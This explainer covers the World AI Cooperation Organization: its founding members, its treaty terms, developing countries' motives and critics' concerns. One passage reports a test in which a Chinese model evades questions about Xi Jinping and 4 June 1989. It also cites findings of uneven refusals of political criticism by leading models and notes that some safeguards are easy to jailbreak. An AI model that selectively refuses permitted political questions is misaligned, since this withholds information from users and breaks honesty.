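# International reactions to the World AI Cooperation Organization

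## What China proposed and which countries have joined

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation, a body that states create by treaty and run together, such as the World Health Organization. It has its seat in Shanghai and works on AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards and international agreements through which governments try to steer how people build and use AI. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November 2026, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

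WAICO is easy to confuse with the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly diplomatic meeting and trade fair in Shanghai. China announced its plan for WAICO at the 2025 conference and held the signing ceremony on the eve of the 2026 conference. Many governments send officials to WAIC without belonging to WAICO.

Before proposing the organization, China had put forward two texts on AI, neither of which created a body with members. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative set out principles, and a 2024 plan dealt with capacity-building, which means providing training, equipment and advice to countries that lack them.

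### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 in a speech opening that year's WAIC. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li argued that global AI governance looked fragmented and that countries needed a common, broadly agreed framework of rules. Li also mentioned risks including deepfakes and confident-sounding false statements from AI models. The newspaper's account of the speech does not cover the new body's powers, budget or likely members.

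On the same day, the conference adopted a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The full text, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Its points cover digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for poorer countries. A conference cannot bind governments, so the plan only lists what China would like them to do. WAICO was more ambitious than the plan because it needed a treaty that governments were willing to sign.

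That autumn, President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, where he addressed the leaders' second session on 1 November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that by the following June China was inviting all parties to join. No country had formally announced membership before the day of the signing, according to the Reuters report *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (Bu, Chen and Chen, 2026).

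Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, and China ratified the agreement on 6 November.

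### What the agreement provides

Most of what outsiders know about the agreement comes from official summaries, and it is unclear whether China or any other signer has published the full text. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement ...* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development "healthy" and "orderly". The ministry adds that the organisation will uphold "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock formula of Chinese diplomacy also used for the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The formula doesn't specify whether decisions would be made by consensus, by majority or by some weighted vote.

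The ministry's summary does not mention an assembly, council, secretariat or head. It also omits the voting rules, the funding arrangements and the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. These provisions would show how much control China has. China would have one vote out of 38 if each member has one, but it would have the most votes if they are weighted by contributions and China contributes the most. Until the text is published, nobody outside the signing governments can tell which arrangement China's partners accepted.

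Part of WAICO's structure appears to have still been open when the 29 states signed. Airlangga Hartarto, the Indonesian minister who signed, told reporters that a founding member would have a chance to shape WAICO's "institutional development", according to ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency. Caixin Global reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, which suggests that the agreement had not already settled the matter.

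Other accounts describe tasks for the organisation beyond those in the ministry's summary. The RCC is a group of post-Soviet communications authorities whose members include six of the original signers. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Forum Macao is a body through which China deals with Portuguese-speaking countries, and its *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) includes joint research and technology exchanges among the aims.

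Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirmed the interest in standards when he described the aim as closer alignment on "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Standard-setting is therefore almost certainly on the agenda. It remains unknown whether members would have to adopt WAICO standards, which matters much more than the mention of standards itself.

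Accounts also conflict on how WAICO relates to the United Nations. Hartarto placed it within the UN framework, a description ANTARA repeated elsewhere, while Caixin Global placed it outside the UN system. The Chinese ministry's wording, which is the closest of the three to the agreement, fits Caixin's account better. It describes an "independent" organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but following the Charter does not make an organisation a UN body, since any group of states can promise to respect it. When a journalist asked how WAICO would relate to the AI governance platform under the UN, Lin replied that China was committed to advancing AI governance under the UN framework and supported several UN texts, but described no formal link between the two.

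The concrete offers of support so far have come from China. In a keynote speech at WAIC on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised to develop centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and to give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

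China made the training pledge in its own name, so the pledge is little guide to WAICO's future budget. China offered the places to developing countries in general and did not mention membership, so a government could in principle take them up without joining WAICO. The number of places is modest. If all 1,000 places a year went to WAICO's 38 members, each would get about 26.

### Which states have signed

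Bu and colleagues at Reuters accounted for only 28 of the original 29 countries: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (including China). ANTARA's full list shows that the 29th is Nicaragua. A second ANTARA list matches the first, except that a translation error replaces Zambia with "cavities".

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names the later signers in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July.

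| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 | Known signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
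| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| All regions | 29 | 8 | 37 |

That is one short of the official figure. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, according to the Xinhua dispatch *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). One more state must therefore have signed, but neither ANTARA's lists nor the ministry's notices of the July signings identify it.

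The dates also don't quite match. Hartarto had said that countries could register as founding members until 30 July, but seven of the eight later signatories did not sign the agreement until 31 July. The official total is hard to reach without counting those seven as founders. Registering and signing may have been separate steps, or China may have allowed a day's delay.

The 38 states make up about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Of the 37 known signers, 28 are in Africa or Asia. Central Asia has the highest share of signers, with four of its five states; only Turkmenistan is not on the list. In Southeast Asia, seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, and Thailand, Singapore, the Philippines and Timor-Leste are not on the list. No member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies is among the 37, and neither is India.

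### Attending, praising, signing and ratifying

Reports of the July events can make support for WAICO look broader than the table does. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference. This figure measures attendance at WAIC, which does not commit a government to anything. It also combines countries with organisations, so it cannot be compared directly with the number of signers.

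Praising WAICO did not mean joining it either. Four guests addressed the opening ceremony: Tokayev, Cambodia's prime minister Hun Manet, Thailand's prime minister Anutin Charnvirakul, and Guterres. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, all four congratulated China on the signing and echoed Xi's proposals. Kazakhstan and Cambodia had signed the day before. Thailand had not, and it is not among the eight states that the ministry recorded at the end of July. Guterres could not sign because he heads an organisation, not a state. ANTARA paraphrased him as hoping that WAICO would become a platform for inclusive and responsible AI. His friendly remarks do not place WAICO under UN authority or give it a UN mandate.

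Signing has legal effect, but it commits a country to less than the phrase "founding member" suggests. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature records that a government accepts the text and intends to seek approval for it at home. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, a state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty's obligations, whatever those are for WAICO. It can also decide not to ratify, as governments fairly often do.

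The signer's rank makes no legal difference, provided that person has authority to sign. Brunei and Togo sent ministers on 31 July. Iran and Sudan used their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam used its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in an ambassador's absence. Pakistan sent its deputy prime minister to Shanghai, which probably shows more political enthusiasm.

A country becomes bound by a treaty through ratification, in which the government formally notifies its partners of its consent after domestic approval, in many countries a vote in parliament. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which exercises the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, gave China's approval on 6 November 2026. Its *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) is a single sentence approving the agreement that China's representative signed in Shanghai. It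 gives no terms and attaches no reservations. The committee also considered a revised Water Law and a law on Antarctic activities in the same sitting, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption ...* (2026).

WAICO's threshold for entering into force is unknown, so it is unclear whether one ratification is enough for the organisation to exist in law. Treaties normally set their own threshold. Where a treaty is silent, the Vienna Convention's default is that every state that negotiated it must consent, which could take years for a group this size. Xi told the July conference that WAICO "has come into being". In November, however, Guo was still talking about the process of preparing its establishment, and said that China would work to turn it into a functioning body, according to Cao and Sun. Guo's account better fits the public record, which shows 38 signatures,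 one announced ratification and no announced secretariat.

Guo also said that China was the first to ratify and that it hoped more countries would join. On 15 November Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, still counted 38 founders and presented China's ratification in under four months as proof of its commitment. By early December no second ratification or 39th member had been widely reported, although foreign media could easily miss a vote in a small country's parliament. China's speed is a poor guide to how fast the others will ratify, since it wrote the proposal, hosts the headquarters and has a legislature that does not defy the government on treaties.

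## Why developing countries signed

Most of the governments that explained why they signed said they wanted to catch up in AI. They asked for training, technology they could adapt, and a say in rules that richer countries would otherwise write without them. Researchers who have studied the proposal say it also appeals because WAICO does not appear to make membership depend on how a country is governed.

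### Access to models, computing power and training

The case for WAICO starts from a real shortage of AI resources in developing countries. António Guterres told the WAIC opening ceremony that a third of humanity was still offline and that developing countries received "just a trickle" of the private money going into AI, according to the official text of his speech, the United Nations' *Secretary-General* (2026). Good regulation alone does little for a country in that position, because it lacks the machines and trained people to build AI systems that would need regulating.

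Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at Brazil's Federal University of ABC, said that 5 million of a 10 million reais grant for AI projects would go to cloud storage contracts with companies such as Amazon or China's Huawei (quoted in León, 2026, *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA*). He favours a closer alliance with China, but warned that Brazil could not absorb Chinese know-how without its own infrastructure and control over its own data.

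Supporters also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies release many of them, and Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". But governments can download these models without joining WAICO, so membership would help them use the models only if it brought the computing power to run them or the people to adapt them.

According to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026), Brazil's government wants WAICO to match what some members can supply with what others need. It also wants the organisation to support training, coordinate national strategies and encourage joint research, including open-source projects. The foreign ministry was vaguer, saying in a note that WAICO stands for "beneficial, safe, ethical" and trustworthy uses of AI (quoted in Farinelli's *Brasil adere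 a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, 2026).

Brazil has also sought Chinese help directly. Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025) describes a memorandum from President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's visit to China in May 2025 that covered AI infrastructure, training and exchanges. Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 Lula had also announced a partnership with the Chinese technology companies Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing capacity and develop Portuguese-language models. Brazil reached both deals outside WAICO, so access to Chinese hardware can't be the only reason it signed.

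Indonesia gave the most detailed list of requests. Hartarto, who signed for Indonesia, said joining would "ensure Indonesia does not fall behind in AI development", ANTARA reported. The day after the signing, at an informal preparatory session of 26 countries in Shanghai, the Indonesian delegation proposed that WAICO start with research and technology transfer, knowledge about smart cities, and training for digital workers, according to ANTARA. Deputy digital minister Angga Raka Prabowo also asked for affordable financing, support for small businesses and the preservation of local languages. ANTARA reported no sums or deadlines for these requests.

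In *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO* (2026), Cameroon's telecoms regulator, ART, connected membership to the country's current work on a legal framework for AI, training modules and its own infrastructure. ART expects WAICO to help share AI's benefits fairly and to pay particular attention to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Pakistan's foreign ministry gave more general reasons. It hoped to narrow the "global AI divide" and promote equitable access to the technology, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*.

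These four governments gave their own reasons for signing, though governments have every reason to make a signature sound worthwhile. Other evidence of enthusiasm comes through Chinese official channels. The Lesotho Tribune's report that Lesotho had joined, for example, drew on a congratulatory note from the Chinese embassy in Maseru. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports Xi Jinping's description of WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", which is China's account of what other countries want.

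### A seat where countries make the rules

Hartarto's other reason was influence. Azzahra (2026), in *Indonesia Joins WAICO as Founder to Shape Global AI Governance*, quotes him saying that a founder has "first access to all discussions on AI developments". There is some sense in this, because WAICO's institutions still seemed unsettled in July, and a country that helps design an organisation usually has more influence over it than one that joins later.

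Lula has argued for years that rich countries should not run international institutions by themselves, and he applies the same view to AI. León reports that Lula wants intergovernmental AI governance in which every state has a seat, and that he has warned against AI becoming a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. The Brazilian government also says that the country cannot depend on any one model, Chinese or Western, and that it engages with every initiative that might help it control its own technology. Brazil therefore seems to be hedging more than siding with China.

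Indonesia's position was similar. Hartarto wanted AI "not monopolized by any single power", a phrase that covers China as well as the United States. Angga asked WAICO to coordinate closely with the UN to avoid duplicating work, and supported regulation that reflects each country's circumstances.

Most older AI groups are harder to join than WAICO. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020, defines itself by human rights and its members' shared democratic values. WAICO has signers as different as Brazil, Cuba, Myanmar and Oman. The best argument for open membership is the practical one that AI products cross borders whatever the politics of the country they reach, and a group of democracies can't write common rules for states it keeps out. People under authoritarian governments also need doctors, teachers and engineers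 who can use AI.

However, none of the four governments said it signed because the organization has no values test. Brazil hardly needed a body without one, as it has belonged to GPAI since 2020. The lack of a test probably matters more to Belarus or Myanmar, which would struggle to pass one.

China has also sought members beyond its usual partners. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that Singapore had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its other AI partnerships. It added that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO.

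### Earlier signs of demand at the United Nations

Developing countries were asking for help with AI before China proposed WAICO. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution that called for more international help with AI capacity-building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. Speaking in Shanghai, Guterres credited China with helping to advance the resolution.

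Later in 2024, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which they co-chair. In UN diplomacy, a "group of friends" is an informal circle of countries that meets to promote a shared cause. It is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members. Zambia signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

The resolution and the group are good evidence that many governments want help with AI, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a new organisation in Shanghai to provide it. Co-sponsoring a non-binding resolution commits a country to almost nothing, and far fewer countries have signed up to WAICO than co-sponsored the 2024 text.

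### What the UN's support amounts to

In his speech at the WAIC opening, Guterres called WAICO the "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which he described as "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership".

The rest of the speech was mostly about the UN's own work. Guterres said that every nation needed a seat at the table, then added that "the table has now been built" through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that had held its first session in Geneva that month. Xinhua's report of the launch quotes the remark about a seat but omits the one about the UN forum. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) covers the same speech without mentioning WAICO.

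Guterres also asked governments to support two UN projects to help developing countries, but he did not ask them to join WAICO. One project is a network of AI capacity-building centres, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions. The other is a proposed Global Fund for AI. Both overlap with what members hope to get from WAICO.

Only Beijing reports the strongest version of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's endorsement. According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guterres told the foreign minister that the UN would "support the WAICO in playing an important role". The ministry also lists three purposes China has for the organisation: making AI benefit people, helping the Global South, and supporting the UN's "primary role" in AI.

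Even if the ministry reported the meeting accurately, a Secretary-General cannot commit the UN's member states, which would have to approve any UN mandate for WAICO. Guterres's support makes it easier for a government to join without seeming to reject the UN, though it brings WAICO no money.

Other people with UN roles were positive but more careful. In *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Golestan Radwan of the UN Environment Programme welcomed more cooperation but said the UN "also has a lot to contribute". Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, called China's offer of 5,000 training places "a real number that will have to be met".

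### Where WAICO fits among fifteen AI initiatives

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to test whether WAICO really would offer something new. In a draft dated June 2026, they compared fifteen international AI bodies, laws and declarations. They looked at who could join each one, how much institutional machinery it had and which principles it emphasised. For each principle they gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combined five of these scores into an index:

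orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, which requires full marks for rights and safety and zero for everything else, or (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1). WAICO scores +2.0, which several combinations could produce. One is full marks for everything except rights, or (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1). Another is full marks for two categories and no emphasis on openness, rights or safety, or (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0). Quite different organisations could therefore get the same score.

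| Initiative | Who can join | Orientation | Development emphasis (0–2) | Formalization (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPAI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
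| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine universal entry with a development-first agenda. The 2023 initiative is a declaration, so no other organisation does. They also found that none of the eight Western-led or like-minded initiatives put development at the centre, and six scored zero for it. This supports the complaint that the older clubs have other priorities.

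The claim that WAICO's position is unique is weaker. Four of the fifteen initiatives are open to every state and have the top score for development, and two of those four belong to the UN system. The orientation index separates the two Chinese initiatives from the UN ones, but UNESCO's text scores only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, the smallest difference the scoring allows. The index also has three positive terms and only two negative ones, so a body with full marks on all five principles would score +1.0, which is also UNESCO's score, and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development.

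One objection to the finding is that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, already has near-universal membership and works to close the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general AI rule-making body. They also argue that it lacks WAICO's "value-neutral, sovereignty-first" approach to membership and would therefore sit near the centre of their map, with the other UN bodies.

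The first half of that reply is reasonable, because the ITU's remit is narrower than AI governance. The second half is doubtful, because any UN member can join the ITU without a political test, and the agency's constitution recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications. Guey and colleagues did not score the ITU, so its place on their map is a guess.

The formalization score gives an initiative one point each for a public charter, a permanent staff, its own money, a voting procedure and a clear list of members. WAICO got 1 out of 5, the same as China's 2023 initiative and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. The signing has probably earned it another point, since it now has a list of founding members, but it still lacks a secretariat, a budget and public voting rules.

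The study has other limits. It scored a proposal before the agreement existed. It covers fifteen prominent cases chosen from more than a hundred, and it did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University, a Chinese state university in Beijing. The data are published, however, so critics can redo the scoring.

They also made three predictions that others could check:

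- **WAICO's members will mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies.** This has held up well. Most of the signers are in Africa or Asia, and no G7 or European Union country is among them. It was also the easiest prediction to make, given how few rich democracies had shown any interest.
- **The founding agreement will set no political condition for membership.** This looks likely, but nobody can confirm it without the full text. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no such condition in its summary. The agreement does commit members to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights, but every UN member has already accepted those.
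- **Few countries will belong to both WAICO and GPAI.** This has also held up. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear both among the known signers and on the GPAI membership list that O Mundo Diplomático (2024) published. The result adds little to the first prediction, though, because GPAI's members are mostly rich countries.

Brazil hosted GPAI's annual workshop in Rio de Janeiro in May 2026, according to LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement two months later. Guey and colleagues had expected little overlap between GPAI and WAICO because they saw the two bodies' members as being "on opposite sides of the field". They also think WAICO is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on common positions and then take them to larger forums. This reading suits Brazil better, because a government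 can join such a caucus and keep its seats in other bodies.

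## What critics fear and how far the evidence supports them

WAICO's critics also expect it to become a caucus, but they worry that China will write its positions. Some think Chinese technology will shape members' choices more than any document, and a few doubt that WAICO will do much.

Most of these critics are researchers speaking for themselves, even when a well-known think tank publishes them. Neither the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) nor the Brookings Institution, both in Washington, seems to have published an assessment of WAICO itself. The *Industrial Policy and Technology* publication list of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, includes a July 2026 comment on Xi Jinping's WAIC speech but no title about WAICO.

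### Agreement in Shanghai, votes at the UN

The argument about norms comes from an old dispute over who should govern digital technology. China prefers rules that governments negotiate among themselves and that leave each state free to control information at home. The main alternative, which diplomats call multistakeholder governance, also includes companies, engineers and civil society groups in the discussion.

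In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Basu (2026) expects China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus and then coordinate members' positions at the United Nations. WAICO's 38 founding members are well short of the 97 votes needed for a majority when all 193 UN members vote. But if they arrived with an agreed text, China would have a large head start.

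Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, thinks WAICO could be influential without agreeing on any text. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, Caster argues that the everyday activities of convening governments, training officials and coordinating research "gradually shape what becomes accepted as international best practice". For example, an official who learns to draft AI rules at a seminar in Shanghai may use its templates and contacts when the ministry needs a law. Caster expects members to promote the same approach in forums more influential than WAICO.

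How easily China could steer WAICO depends partly on the organization's voting rules, which the official summaries leave out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, describes them in an article-by-article analysis of the agreement. A Council of all members decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the membership must attend. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and a decision at a meeting that small would need 18 votes if nobody abstained, so China could not pass anything alone.

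China could have much more influence at the start. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and China has already ratified it. In a three-member WAICO, two members would make a quorum. Magliveras says that one vote could then carry a decision, but this is true only if the other member abstains, because one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. Even so, China and one or two partners could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most founders had a vote.

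Money is another possible source of influence. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as it does not distort WAICO's purposes. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Alex He (2026) expects China to provide much of the funding for training and infrastructure projects. Members that depend on those projects may be reluctant to vote against China.

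None of this lets WAICO impose China's norms on anyone. Its functions include aligning members' rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could one day produce binding principles without a new treaty. But he cites no article that gives the Council power to bind a member that objects. Caster also concedes that China's bid to lead AI governance is still "more aspirational than impactful". The realistic fear is that WAICO would slowly persuade others to adopt China's norms, which would be hard to detect for several years.

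### Political censorship under the name of safety

The agreement commits members to "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, but the effect of that commitment depends heavily on how they interpret "safe". In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that contacts close to China's regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information. The regulators paid much less attention to AI systems escaping human control.

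The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) fears that this definition will spread. HRIC (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from Communist Party narratives as a security risk. If other countries adopted those standards as a safety framework, they could import the political rules along with the useful parts.

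HRIC also tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. When asked to evaluate Xi or the Communist Party, or to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided the question and suggested another topic. It gave a direct and detailed evaluation of Donald Trump.

The test is believable but small. HRIC does not say how many times it asked each question, or whether it used Moonshot's own service or ran the downloaded weights. The difference matters because a company can filter answers on its own service without changing the underlying model. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to answer differently. A ministry with skilled engineers could remove much of the censorship this way, but the ministries most likely to want WAICO's help are those without such engineers, and they would probably use the model unchanged.

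Some models from other countries have this problem too. HRIC reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, including some from outside China. When a request for political criticism concerned a restrictive country, the models turned it down 34 percent of the time. For more permissive countries, the figure was 14 percent. A government that bought an American model instead of a Chinese one might not avoid the bias.

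The link to WAICO is the weakest part of HRIC's case. Magliveras's account of the agreement includes no requirement that members use Chinese models or adopt China's content rules. A WAICO safety test that penalized models for political criticism would strongly support HRIC's fear, but WAICO has not announced any tests. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suggests that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing, since studies have found the safeguards of some leading Chinese models easier to bypass with prompts ("jailbreak") than those of comparable Western ones.

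### Standards that arrive with the technology

Blablová thinks Chinese norms and standards may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Suppose a health ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model and pays a Chinese cloud company to run it. Its engineers retrain the model on local records and build their software around the cloud company's tools. In later tenders, the ministry requires systems that work with what it already has. Within a few years, the original supplier's technical choices become the national standard in practice, without a vote.

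Switching would mean redoing much of this work. Chinese AI companies have experienced this because US export controls have pushed them towards domestic chips. Graylin reports that adapting models to those chips takes a lot of engineering time, and the chips also perform worse.

Basu sees a precedent in the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure projects abroad, which has supplied 5G networks and facial recognition systems to several continents. He argues that the position of companies such as Huawei gives Beijing leverage over how countries use the equipment and which standards apply to it. He also accepts that Chinese products are often cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western ones. Buyers may therefore have decided that these advantages outweighed the dependence.

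Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls China's strategy "selective shaping", according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026), an explainer that the staff of the magazine India's World prepared with AI assistance. In this view, China concentrates on technical standards, training and coalitions of developing countries, where it has an advantage, rather than trying to redesign all of AI governance. Wang (2025) used the phrase before WAICO existed, in *China's Approach to International AI Governance*, to describe China's shift from accepting other countries' rules to promoting its own.

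"Selective shaping" describes WAICO's agenda well, since the agenda includes all three areas. The term is less useful for predicting whether the strategy will work, because a country can concentrate on standards and still fail to get others to adopt them.

The fear about dependence is less justified for open-weight models, because they tie users down less than most technology does. A government can run a Chinese model on its own machines or on an American company's cloud, and it can keep using the model if relations with Beijing go bad. The serious lock-in comes from the cloud services, chips and custom software around the model.

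The other reply is that Chinese models were spreading quickly before WAICO existed. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. In the last week of June 2026, OpenRouter counted 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for Chinese models, 78 percent more than for American models. These figures cover only one marketplace, but its developers didn't need an intergovernmental organisation to find Chinese AI.

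China's 2025 plan also calls for working through three existing standards bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the ISO and the IEC), according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). This is somewhat reassuring, but a group of countries could still agree on a position at WAICO and then vote for it together at the ISO.

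WAICO could still speed up adoption of Chinese technology. The agreement provides for the supply-matching platform that Brazil wanted, and because China has by far the largest AI industry of any member, even a neutral platform could become a sales channel for Chinese companies. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from the European standards bodies' office in China, leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. The contracts that result from the platform would provide much of the answer. For now, the fear of dependence is well founded with regard to Chinese technology exports, but much less so with regard to WAICO itself.

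### How much WAICO will actually do

Blablová herself doubts that WAICO is mainly a body for setting norms. On present evidence, she sees it as an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Much of the record fits this view, since neither China's training pledge nor Brazil's AI deals with Chinese partners went through WAICO.

On 17 July China's main economic planning agency also published an eight-point plan for international AI cooperation. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026), from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan never names WAICO. This could mean that WAICO has a real agenda, or equally that Chinese ministries will do the work themselves under WAICO's name.

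Trivium's Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes in it. The eight countries that signed at the end of July included Vietnam and Georgia, which broadened the list a little, but none was a rich democracy.

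*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, compares WAICO to the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries took up that treaty. The comparison is loose, because the treaty asked governments to give up military options, while WAICO offers them training and technology. WAICO has also already signed up 38 countries.

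The doubts about WAICO's substance conflict with the fear about its effect on norms. An organisation that only relabels existing projects cannot also be changing how the world governs AI. Critics can hold a weaker combination of the two views, as Blablová does. She thinks WAICO could run few projects of its own and still give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". But critics who call WAICO both an empty shell and a serious threat to liberal norms need to explain how an organisation with so little substance could threaten those norms.

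Better evidence could decide between the two views:

| Evidence | If WAICO is changing norms | If WAICO is a container |
|---|---|---|
| UN votes on AI | Members move towards China's positions more than similar non-members do | Members vote as they did before |
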